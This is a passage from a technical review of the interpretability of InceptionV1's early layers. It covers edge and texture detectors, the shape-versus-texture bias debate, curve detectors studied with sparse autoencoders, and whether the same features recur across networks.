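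Researchers usually score these programs with the F-measure, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of detected boundary pixels that are correct and recall R is the share of true boundary pixels that the program finds. People score about 0.80 when compared with one another. On a later, larger version of the same image collection, *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (Xie and Tu, 2015) lists Canny at 0.600 and gPb, a descendant of Martin's detector, at 0.726. The difference is only a rough measure of how much extra cues help, since gPb includes other improvements.

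Mély and colleagues compared cues more systematically, using short stereo videos to include motion and depth as well as brightness and colour. They trained a classifier on each cue alone and on all four together. Brightness and colour were the most informative single cues, and combining all four was significantly better than using any one. However, how accurate a cue was on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the combination. The same problem affects ablation. Removing the colour inputs of unit 345 might barely change its responses to photographs, because brightness usually changes at the same borders. Images in which only colour changes at the border would show that the unit can use colour.

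Any local detector is limited by how little of the image it covers. Zitnick and Parikh (2012) found that people who saw only small image patches did no better than the best contour-detection programs of the time. Someone who sees a whole photograph can recognise a chair and infer where its edge must be. A unit in mixed3b has a receptive field of at most 91 pixels, so we should not expect it to closely match outlines drawn by people.

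### Reading edges from the layers of a classifier

Xie and Tu trained an existing classifier, VGG-16, to draw boundaries. They attached an output to each of its five stages and trained each output to reproduce outlines drawn by people.

| Stage of VGG-16 | Receptive field (pixels) | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 92 | 0.740 |
| 5 | 196 | 0.606 |
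| All five, combined with learned weights | – | 0.782 |

The first stage scored about the same as Canny, and scores peaked in the two stages whose receptive fields are close in size to those of mixed3a and mixed3b. This agrees with the catalogue, which lists boundary detectors in mixed3b but not in the first layers. The fifth stage probably did worse partly because its positions are 16 pixels apart, too far to place a line precisely.

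The scores do not show what the original classifier had learned, though, because Xie and Tu adjusted the weights of the whole network while training it on outlines. Freezing the classifier and training only the outputs would measure the boundary information already present. In InceptionV1, one could also compare an output that uses all 480 units of mixed3b with one that uses only the catalogue's boundary family. If the boundary family alone did nearly as well, that would be good evidence that its label is accurate.

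### Texture units and how to test them

The catalogue's texture units include units for hatching and for fine and coarse patterns in conv2d2, and units for fur in the mixed layers. Mixed3b also contains more elaborate types, such as unit 276, which compares the texture in the centre with the texture around it.

"Texture" can mean two things here. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define it as a region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that its average properties are the same throughout. By this definition a single bottle is not a texture, but a wall of bottles is. A unit could respond to such averages, or it could detect one small pattern that the texture happens to repeat. Three tests distinguish the two, provided the experimenter records the response at one fixed position:

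| Test image | Unit that follows statistics | Unit that detects one pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The texture, shifted by a few pixels | Similar response | Response rises and falls |
| New images with the same statistics | Similar response | Response varies widely |
| One copy of the repeated element on a plain background | Weak response | Strong response |

The fixed position matters because a repeated pattern will line up with a unit's filter somewhere in the image. Taking the highest response over all positions, as is usual when choosing dataset examples, would make a detector of one pattern seem invariant to shifts.

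The second test requires images that share statistics but differ in layout. A common method uses the Gram matrix of a network layer, G_ij = (1/N) Σ_p a_i(p) a_j(p), where a_i(p) is the response of unit i at position p and N is the number of positions. Each entry measures how strongly two units respond together, averaged over the image, so the matrix does not record where anything is. A computer can start from a noise image and alter it until its Gram matrix matches that of a photographed texture. Neuroscientists have used images with matched statistics to study visual area V2.

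The Gram matrix to be matched should come from a layer before the tested unit's, or from another network. In the Gram matrix of the unit's own layer, the diagonal entry G_ii is the unit's average squared response. Matching that matrix would force this average to be the same in every image and weaken the test.

Texture labels are among the least certain in the catalogue, partly because nobody seems to have run such tests across the family. Feature visualisation can also mislead. If it maximises a unit's response at all positions at once, the image fills with copies of whatever the unit detects, and even a corner detector may look like a texture unit.

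People also agree less about textures than about shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the object class that a shape or texture came from. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures on images they had prepared carefully, and 0.73 and 0.29 on an older set of images that mix the two. This gap is a reason to have more than one person check the texture families, although naming an object is a different task from labelling a unit.

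### Do ImageNet classifiers rely on texture?

The older set of images comes from Geirhos and colleagues, whose work made texture central to a dispute about how classifiers recognise objects. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people and 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The other three networks ranged from 17.2 per cent (VGG-16) to 42.9 per cent (AlexNet).

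This preference depended on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting, the share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 per cent. They also tested networks whose units respond only to small patches of the image. With 9×9-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 70 per cent of the time on ImageNet, but only 10 per cent on the painted version. Small details therefore carry a lot of information about ImageNet's labels, although a small detail can be part of an object's shape as well as a texture.

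*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the experiment on three grounds. The texture images also contained colour and pieces of shape. Style transfer increased the amount of texture by spreading it over the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

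Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they shuffled square pieces of the image, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

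| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97 | 83 | 94 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 |
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, but their treatments were not equally strong. By their own measures, with nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52 per cent of an image's texture, whereas the finer shuffle left only 18 per cent of its shape. Part of the gap between 80 and 28 may therefore reflect how much of each cue the treatments removed. Shuffling also creates a grid of false borders where brightness, colour and texture change at once, which should excite boundary detectors. The researchers acknowledge that their treatments leave residual cues and can introduce artefacts.

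Kim and colleagues criticise both studies for relying on ratios. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. With a restricted choice of labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in 20 per cent of the mixed images of Geirhos and colleagues and the texture in 30 per cent, so the shape share leaves out about half of their answers. When the networks could choose any ImageNet label, the figures fell to 4 and 21 per cent. Kim and colleagues made separate shape and texture images from classes that are easy to recognise by shape or by texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the mixed images. However, Kim and colleagues chose the two sets to be about equally recognisable,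 which makes a balanced result more likely, and a network no longer has to choose between cues within one image.

Training changes the result enough to show that convolutional classifiers are not texture-biased by nature. The evidence does not show how much an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses texture. The original finding still holds for InceptionV1 when shape and texture conflict in that particular way.

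Finding texture or shape units in a network adds little to this argument, because a unit's presence does not show how much the final answer depends on it. InceptionV1 has curve and boundary detectors in mixed3b, yet more than two thirds of its counted answers matched texture rather than shape. Comparing the number of units in each family would not help either, since a few units can have a large effect.

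*The Shape of Events* (2026) studies filters and behaviour together, using a functional taxonomy of first-layer filters alongside cue-conflict and patch-shuffle tests. For InceptionV1, one could hold the texture units of mixed3a and mixed3b at their average responses and repeat the cue-conflict test to see whether the network classified more images by shape. The result would be hard to interpret because early vision doesn't separate shape from texture. Unit 345 uses changes in texture to find the outlines of objects, so holding texture units constant could also make shapes harder to recognise.

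## Curve detectors and whether single units are the right entries

A catalogue of units is useful only if single units are a sensible way to divide up what the network detects. The curve detectors of mixed3b are the best family for checking this, because researchers have described them first as ten units, then as a larger set of directions, and most recently as one continuous structure.

A layer's responses at one position in the image form a list of numbers, one for each unit. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across that list, such as two parts of one unit to one part of another. A single unit is the simplest direction, with every other unit's proportion at zero. The next layer's filters take weighted sums of these numbers, so they can respond to any direction as easily as to a single unit.

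### Ten units in mixed3b

Cammarata and colleagues argued that curves themselves cause the ten units to respond, that the units respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Feature visualisation produced curves even with a diversity term. For photographs, the researchers multiplied each mixed3a response by its weight to the curve detector to measure how much each input contributed. This revealed faint curves in some photographs that Cammarata had sorted as having no curves. The hand-written units of *Curve Circuits* support the claim with evidence from the weights.

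For the second claim, the researchers drew curves of varying orientation and radius. Each unit responded to a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in had little effect. Tight curves excited a unit over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tight curve turns through more angles, and a full circle contains them all. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, still produced some response, but only in a narrow band of orientations.

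That partial response to edges could mean that the units detect anything at the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew corners, which excited a unit when one arm lay along its preferred curve. They then rounded the corners in stages, and the strongest response rose at each stage. This is good evidence that curvature matters as well as orientation.

The third claim is harder to establish because unit 379 responds in only about a tenth of cases, and the frequency of a response falls exponentially with its strength. Strong responses are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves produce a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors. A curve in a photograph therefore doesn't reliably produce a strong response.

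Counting images may be the wrong measure, since a weak response has little effect on the next layer. The researchers also weighted each response by its size, so that a response of 500 to one image in 500 counts as much as a response of 10 to one image in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of unit 379's output. Some of the rest comes from faint curves that the sorting missed, but other patterns may also contribute.

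The fourth claim is only approximately true. Ten evenly spaced tuning curves would peak 36 degrees apart, but the actual spacing is uneven, with two wide gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the opposite side. "Double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, help fill the gaps.

### Extra curve detectors in combinations of units

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found curve detectors at several of the missing orientations by searching for directions instead of units. The search used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's responses as

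x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the list of responses at one position, b is a constant, each d_i is a learned direction, and f_i(x) is the nonnegative amount of that direction in x. Researchers call each direction, with its amount, a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the amounts, each scaled by the length of its direction. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding makes the same trade-off, but here a weighted sum and a ReLU calculate the amounts in a single step.

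Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five early layers. To save computing time, Gorton trained on only one branch in each of the two mixed layers.

| Layer | Units | Features per unit | Features | λ (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.1 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 3.5 |

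The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton favoured positions with strong responses, because most positions show background and produce weak ones. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion examples, including many repeats. Gorton also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 had small errors in its normalisation step that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone comparing units with the catalogue should first check their copy for these errors.

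When Gorton repeated the tests with drawn curves, some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others preferred orientations between those the detectors prefer. Such an in-between feature doesn't necessarily contain anything that the ten units lack. For example, suppose two units prefer 0° and 50°, and each unit's response is the cosine of twice the distance from its preferred orientation, reaching zero 45° away. A feature that adds the two responses and subtracts 1 is strongest at 25°, halfway between them.

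| Orientation of the curve | Unit at 0° | Unit at 50° | Sum minus 1, after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 25° | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 40° | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 50° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the two units were 60° or more apart, the sum would be no higher in the middle than at either end, so a feature between them would have to draw on other units. Listing the units that contribute most to each new feature would show which case applies. The catalogue would already contain the information if these were only the neighbouring curve detectors, but if they included unlabelled units or units with other labels, it would be missing part of what those units do.

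### Splitting units with several meanings

There is good reason to expect contributions from other units, because the autoencoders also divided several units that had mixed or missing labels.

| Unit | Description as a unit | Features it contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1, unit 44 | Unsorted | Brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast, complex Gabor |
| mixed3b, unit 359 | Double curve | Two curves at different orientations, and a double curve |
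| mixed3b, unit 376 | Boundary, with a preference for fur on one side | A general boundary, and a boundary with fur, both at the same orientation |

Unit 44 shows that polysemantic units occur as early as the second layer, where the patterns are so simple that one might expect each to have its own unit. Unit 376 is a milder case. Both of its features are boundaries, so one could reasonably keep its original label and add a note about fur.

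Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve feature for unit 359 was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of the penalty λ to check. As λ increased, the double-curve feature's highest response fell while those of the two single-curve features rose. A larger penalty alone would tend to weaken all three, so the opposite changes suggest that the unit's response consists of two separate curves.

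Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not attempt a systematic count, so they don't show what share of the 1,056 units are polysemantic or how many curve features exist. But the examples are more reliable than a page of top images would be, because Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of response for each feature.

An autoencoder trained on a single branch also cannot show whether a feature extends into other branches. When Gorton trained one on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many seem to be spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the earlier finding that all the curve-related units are in that branch. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025)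 reports further examples of specialised branches in the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e.

### Grouping features by rotation and reflection

An autoencoder does not sort its features into families, and comparing the features' directions has the same problem with rotation as comparing the weights of units. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) addresses this by including the rotations in the training.

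Each photograph appears in 32 versions, which are 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and their mirror images. The program records mixed3b's 480 responses at the matching point in every version and joins them into one list of 15,360 numbers. A group crosscoder then learns to predict the whole list from the responses to the unaltered photograph alone. Each feature therefore has 32 parts, which describe how the layer responds as the pattern turns or flips.

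Rotating a feature now only means rearranging its parts. The similarity of features i and j is the best match over all 32 rearrangements g:

S_ij = max_g cos(d_i, g·d_j)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two curve features that differ only by one of these rotations or reflections score 1, so they end up in the same family.

Gorton plotted the features on a flat map, where they formed clusters that largely matched the catalogue's families. Some clusters were also ordered internally. One ran from rounded divots to sharp corners. An ordinary autoencoder's features formed less distinct families, but the comparison wasn't equal because its map used similarities without any rotation, which would separate curves at different angles. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye. A measured rate of agreement with the catalogue's labels would be more convincing.

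The parts of a single feature also show its symmetry. A curve feature matches itself only after a 360° rotation, while a line feature does so after 180°. A cataloguer could use this to distinguish long, gentle curves from lines without drawing test images.

### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues, at the company Goodfire and several universities, describe the whole curve family as a single object. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, replaces single directions with blocks of them:

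x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

D_g is a block of directions, and z_g lists the amount of each direction, which can be positive or negative. In the version used for curves, the directions within a block are perpendicular to one another. At each position, the program keeps a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest overall amounts, and sets the rest to zero. An active block can therefore use any mixture of its directions and still count as one block toward the limit. The overall amount measures how strongly a pattern is present, and the mixture indicates which variety of the pattern it is.

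With 16 directions in a block, one block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues recorded the block's contribution m(θ) as the curve's orientation θ went from 0° to 360°. Because the curve ends where it started, m(θ) traces a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves called harmonics:

m(θ) = m_0 + Σ_k [u_k cos(kθ) + v_k sin(kθ)]

The k-th harmonic completes k cycles while the curve makes one full turn. The first distinguishes every orientation. The second repeats every 180°, so it has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version. The third repeats every 120°. A harmonic's share of the variance is |u_k|² + |v_k|² divided by the total over all harmonics.

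| Share of variance (%) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The curve block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null test: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The null test is necessary because harmonics can reproduce any closed loop, including a random one. Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of equal total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The noise spread thinly over hundreds of harmonics. The measured second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times larger than in the null test, so noise can't explain them.

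But the null test doesn't rule out separate curve detectors. In the earlier invented example, each unit's response reaches zero 45° from its peak. The first four harmonics of one such tuning curve have shares of about 45, 31, 16 and 6 per cent. Moving the curve to another orientation shifts the harmonics without changing their sizes, so any number of these units, at any spacing, has the same shares. These shares are close to those in the first row of the table, so the harmonics mainly reflect how wide and smooth the tuning is.

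Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, call the harmonics symmetries that the model has learned. They say that curve units whose responses repeat every 180° read the second harmonic. Any response that repeats every 180° consists only of even harmonics, so this describes those units accurately but doesn't explain why they formed.

### Whether separate curve features come from the method

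Fel and colleagues argue that the separate curve features are "an artifact of the featurizer" and not a property of the network. In their view, a sparse autoencoder must cut a continuous family into pieces because it can use only single directions.

An experiment with artificial data supports them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no natural divisions. As the number of available features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly. In this case the number of features depended on how many the experimenter allowed.

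However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped improving early and did not divide the circle further. InceptionV1 may be closer to this second case, because a clear curve activates the curve detectors more strongly than a faint one. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks.

The strongest reason for caution about counting features comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study of language models and artificial data. They found that autoencoders often represent a manifold (a smooth, possibly curved shape, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere) with a mixture of narrowly and broadly tuned features, many of them redundant. Different training runs can also divide the same manifold in different, equally valid ways. A curve feature at 70° in one run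 might therefore have no exact counterpart in the next.

The argument is much weaker for the ten units. They formed during training, before anyone applied an autoencoder, and the ReLU acts on each of them separately. A block has no preferred directions, because rotating the directions within it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A block of 16 directions can also include all ten units, so it could cover every orientation whether the network represents curves as a continuous family or as ten separate cases.

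Block-sparse methods also rely on an assumption. Fel and colleagues designed artificial data to match the assumption behind their method, adding together points from known shapes. On this data, block-sparse methods recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard autoencoder. Fel and colleagues describe any such method as a hypothesis about how a network organises its responses.

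An experiment on later layers would be more decisive. One could replace the curve block's contribution with its value for another orientation, vary that orientation through 360° in small steps, and record the responses of mixed4a. If those responses changed smoothly, even at orientations between those the ten units prefer, the continuous description would capture something the network uses. Fel and colleagues have shown that moving within a block changes the output of SDXL, an image generator, but their result does not establish how InceptionV1 uses its curve block.

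### What a catalogue should list

Units should remain the main entries. Everyone who loads the same trained network gets the same 1,056 units in the same order and can inspect their weights. Features lack this stability because their number and directions depend on the autoencoder's size, penalty and training run, and on the branches it covers.

Features are still the best way to record what a polysemantic unit does. The entry for unit 359 should list both curve orientations, and the entry for unit 44 should list its several kinds of pattern instead of "unsorted". Each added feature should come with the settings that produced it and the number of training runs it appeared in. A feature that appears in only one run is better left out.

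Continuous families need a different kind of entry, which lists the property that varies and its range. For curve detectors, the entry would list orientation from 0° to 360°, each unit's tuning curve, and the remaining gaps in coverage. The same format would suit high-low frequency detectors but not textures, which lack such a property. A family should get a continuous entry only after someone has measured its units' responses across the whole range, because ten labelled examples at different angles do not show how the units respond to the angles in between.

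## Checking whether the same families appear in other networks

The catalogue's unit numbers apply only to one trained copy of InceptionV1, because even retraining the same design from different random weights would put the units in another order. The catalogue is useful beyond that network only if similar families form elsewhere. Olah and colleagues proposed that they do, and called the idea universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described the claim as speculative, and wrote that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few networks of particular importance to society.

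### Three claims and their tests

Discussions of universality often conflate three claims. The first is that two networks have the same units, so that a unit in one responds to the same image patches as a unit in the other. The second is that they share a subspace, which means that weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's responses, whether or not individual units correspond. The third is that they share a circuit, in which similar weights connect similar units.

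| Claim | Test | How a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | Compare feature visualisations by eye | The searcher accepts a vague resemblance |
| Same units | Pair units whose responses to the same images correlate | The two units detect different things that occur together |
| Same subspace | Predict one network's responses from the other's, or calculate a similarity score | The units may be unrecognisable mixtures in one of the networks |
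| Same circuit | Compare the weights between matched units | Errors in matching the units carry over to the weights |

Gabor filters show how one of the first two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose four filters have the same orientation and wavelength and differ only in phase. One network has filters A and B, with phases of 0° and 90°, and another has C and D, with phases of 45° and 135°. If both networks receive stripes of that orientation and wavelength at every possible shift, the correlation between two filters' responses, before the ReLU, is the cosine of their phase difference.

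| Filter | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (45°) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71A + 0.71B |
| D (135°) | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71A + 0.71B |

No filter in either pair has an exact counterpart in the other, but the two pairs span the same subspace. Someone cataloguing the filters would also put all four in one family, so a family can recur across networks even when its individual units don't.

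A common score for comparing subspaces is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two networks' responses, with a row for each image position and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for the two pairs of filters above, and it stays at 1 under any rotation of either network's units. It would also be 1 for a layer of clean Gabor filters and a layer in which every unit mixed several of them. A high CKA is therefore not evidence that a catalogue's families exist in the second network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also cites work showing that a network's width and depth can inflate similarity measures.

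### Recognising units by eye

Olah and colleagues supported their claim with pictures of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They still called this evidence anecdotal. It covers two families out of dozens, and they gave no count of matching units or of candidates they had rejected.

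The more units a search covers, the more likely it is to find a match by chance. If each unrelated unit had a 1 per cent chance of passing for a curve detector, a layer of 256 such units would have a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one apparent curve detector. A set of detectors that covers every orientation is much less likely to turn up by chance, so a family with a predictable set of members is better evidence than a single lookalike.

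### Pairing units by their responses

Units in different networks can be compared by correlating their responses, without judging them by eye. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. Their accuracies were similar, from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. The researchers recorded every unit's responses to the validation photographs and correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

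| Layer | Units | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

The networks had the same design and were trained on the same photographs and labels, which should have made matching easy, but many early units still lacked a close counterpart. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second layer, so the 37 per cent figure may be a rough guide to the result for mixed3a.

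Correlations between matched units in conv1 ranged from near 0.3 to near 1. Seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which can also detect non-linear relationships. Forcing every unit to have its own partner sometimes produced much worse pairs than letting units share one. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same patterns. If one has six such units and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

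A unit with no match in the other network may still belong to a family that network has. Two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart have a correlation of zero before the ReLU and about −0.15 after it, so this test would count them as unrelated. The 17 per cent for conv1 could include many such cases. The test could also match units from different families. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would correlate strongly on ImageNet because dogs have fur. Tuning curves would correct both errors. An experimenter could run a family's tests on every unit of the second network, using pass marks fixed in advance on InceptionV1, and report how many units pass and which orientations they cover.

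*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended response matching to eight very different models, including a supervised classifier, networks trained without labels, and image generators. The program compared units from all layers and kept a pair only if each was among the other's five most correlated units. It then looked for units in a generator that had a partner in every other network. Merging duplicates typically left around 50 shared concepts for each set of images. Some were parts of objects, but others were as simple as contours, shading or the colour red.

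Fifty is a small number, partly because the test has a strict requirement for the number of networks. But it sets no minimum correlation, so the most correlated pair of units in any two networks passes automatically, even if the networks have nothing in common. The test therefore needs a control. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a version of the test that keeps only mutual best matches, which found very few pairs in untrained networks.

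The same paper measured how the number of matched units changes with network size in language models and vision transformers. The vision transformers had between 40,000 and 600,000 units. The number of matched units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units would therefore have roughly three to five times as many matched units, and their share of the total would fall by half or more. Matched units also became more selective in larger networks, while the other units remained less selective.

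Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The most useful features get units that represent little else, and these units recur across networks. The other features share units in combinations that vary between networks. If this also holds for early convolutional layers, which they did not examine, clean families such as curve detectors should recur more reliably than polysemantic units or the catalogue's unsorted units.

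### Testing for a shared subspace

When a unit has no single counterpart in the other network, a few of that network's units may still reproduce its activity together. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit's activity from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them into units differently, as in the example with four Gabor filters.

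The figures support this better for conv1 than for conv2. Without a penalty, the prediction error was 0.170 in conv1 and 0.372 in conv2. Under the heaviest penalty, it was about 0.52 in conv1 and 0.51 in conv2, which is presumably close to the error of a prediction that carries no useful information. Even an unrestricted weighted sum therefore removed about two thirds of the error in conv1 and only a little over a quarter in conv2.

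Transfer experiments test whether later layers can work with early layers trained on different classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new later layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, the new network was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on that half. Copying a third layer reduced accuracy slightly, and copying more layers reduced it further.

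In one control, copying layers into a new network for the same classes also lowered accuracy when the copying stopped in the middle layers, so some of the drop comes from separating layers that had adapted to each other. In a second control, frozen random filters did far worse than copied ones, and three or more layers of them reduced accuracy almost to chance, so the first two layers must have learned something generally useful.

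Early layers can transfer well between networks even if the networks learned different units. A network's second layer transfers almost perfectly, even though more than a third of its units may lack a close match in a sister network. The retrained later layers can adapt to whatever units they receive, so successful transfer shows that early features are useful for another task, but not that training on that task would have produced them.

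In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured shared subspaces on a much larger scale. They took each unit's highest response anywhere in an image, found the principal components of these responses in each layer, and tried to predict each component from all the layers of another network. They defined a component's universality as the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across the other networks. They did this for 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine with the same architecture but different training tasks.

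Most of the more than 200,000 dimensions had universality scores near 0, and a small group scored near 1. The pattern held in all three sets and at every depth, so shared dimensions are not confined to early layers. Chen and Bonner also found that the shared dimensions of trained networks were the ones most similar to human brain activity. But the number of idiosyncratic dimensions is hard to interpret, because a component that accounts for a tiny part of a layer's activity counts as much as the largest one. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because they processed the same photographs. A subspace score for early vision should therefore always be reported with the score for untrained copies.

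Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for shared features directly. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained a single set of 6,144 features on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised classifier. At each training step, they converted one network's responses into feature amounts, then reconstructed the responses of all three networks from those amounts. More than a thousand features were active about equally often in each network, and the shared features included curves, crosses and colours.

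This training rewards features that the networks have in common, so it may overstate how universal they are. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their features with those of autoencoders trained separately on each network. Only 38 per cent had a reasonably similar counterpart in the classifier's autoencoder, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's. All the responses came from the networks' last layers, so the curves they found are not evidence of curve detectors in early vision.

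The study by Mahner and colleagues has the same limitation, since its main analysis concerns the second-to-last layers of 162 networks, but its control would be useful here. The researchers summarised each network's representation of 22,248 photographs as 50 dimensions and paired the dimensions of every two networks. They then shuffled the order of the photographs in one network of each pair to measure how much agreement chance would produce. After correction for chance, agreement scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Neither architecture, training objective, data, size nor accuracy explained which dimensions recurred.

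### Testing for a shared circuit

The claim about circuits has the least evidence. Olah and colleagues wanted to test it by finding the same features across several layers of several networks and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them, but they had not done so.

Raw weights from two networks are not directly comparable. Multiplying a unit's bias and incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). One remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input and divide by the standard deviation of the receiving unit's weighted sum. A weight of 0.2 from an input with a standard deviation of 10 then has the same scaled value as a weight of 2 from an input with a standard deviation of 1, provided the receiving units' weighted sums have equal standard deviations.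 Comparing randomly chosen units from the same layers would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

If a family's units have known orientations, it can be compared across networks without finding an exact counterpart for each unit. For example, one could average the weights between early and later curve detectors in another network at each difference in angle, and check whether the averages change from excitation to inhibition as they do in InceptionV1.

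High-low frequency detectors provide a partial test of whether the same families appear in other networks. The detectors in several networks have both fine-detail and coarse-detail inputs, but in AlexNet these inputs come directly from the first layer instead of from texture units. The same kind of unit can therefore form through a shorter circuit, so finding a familiar unit does not establish how the network computes it.

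### What changes the families

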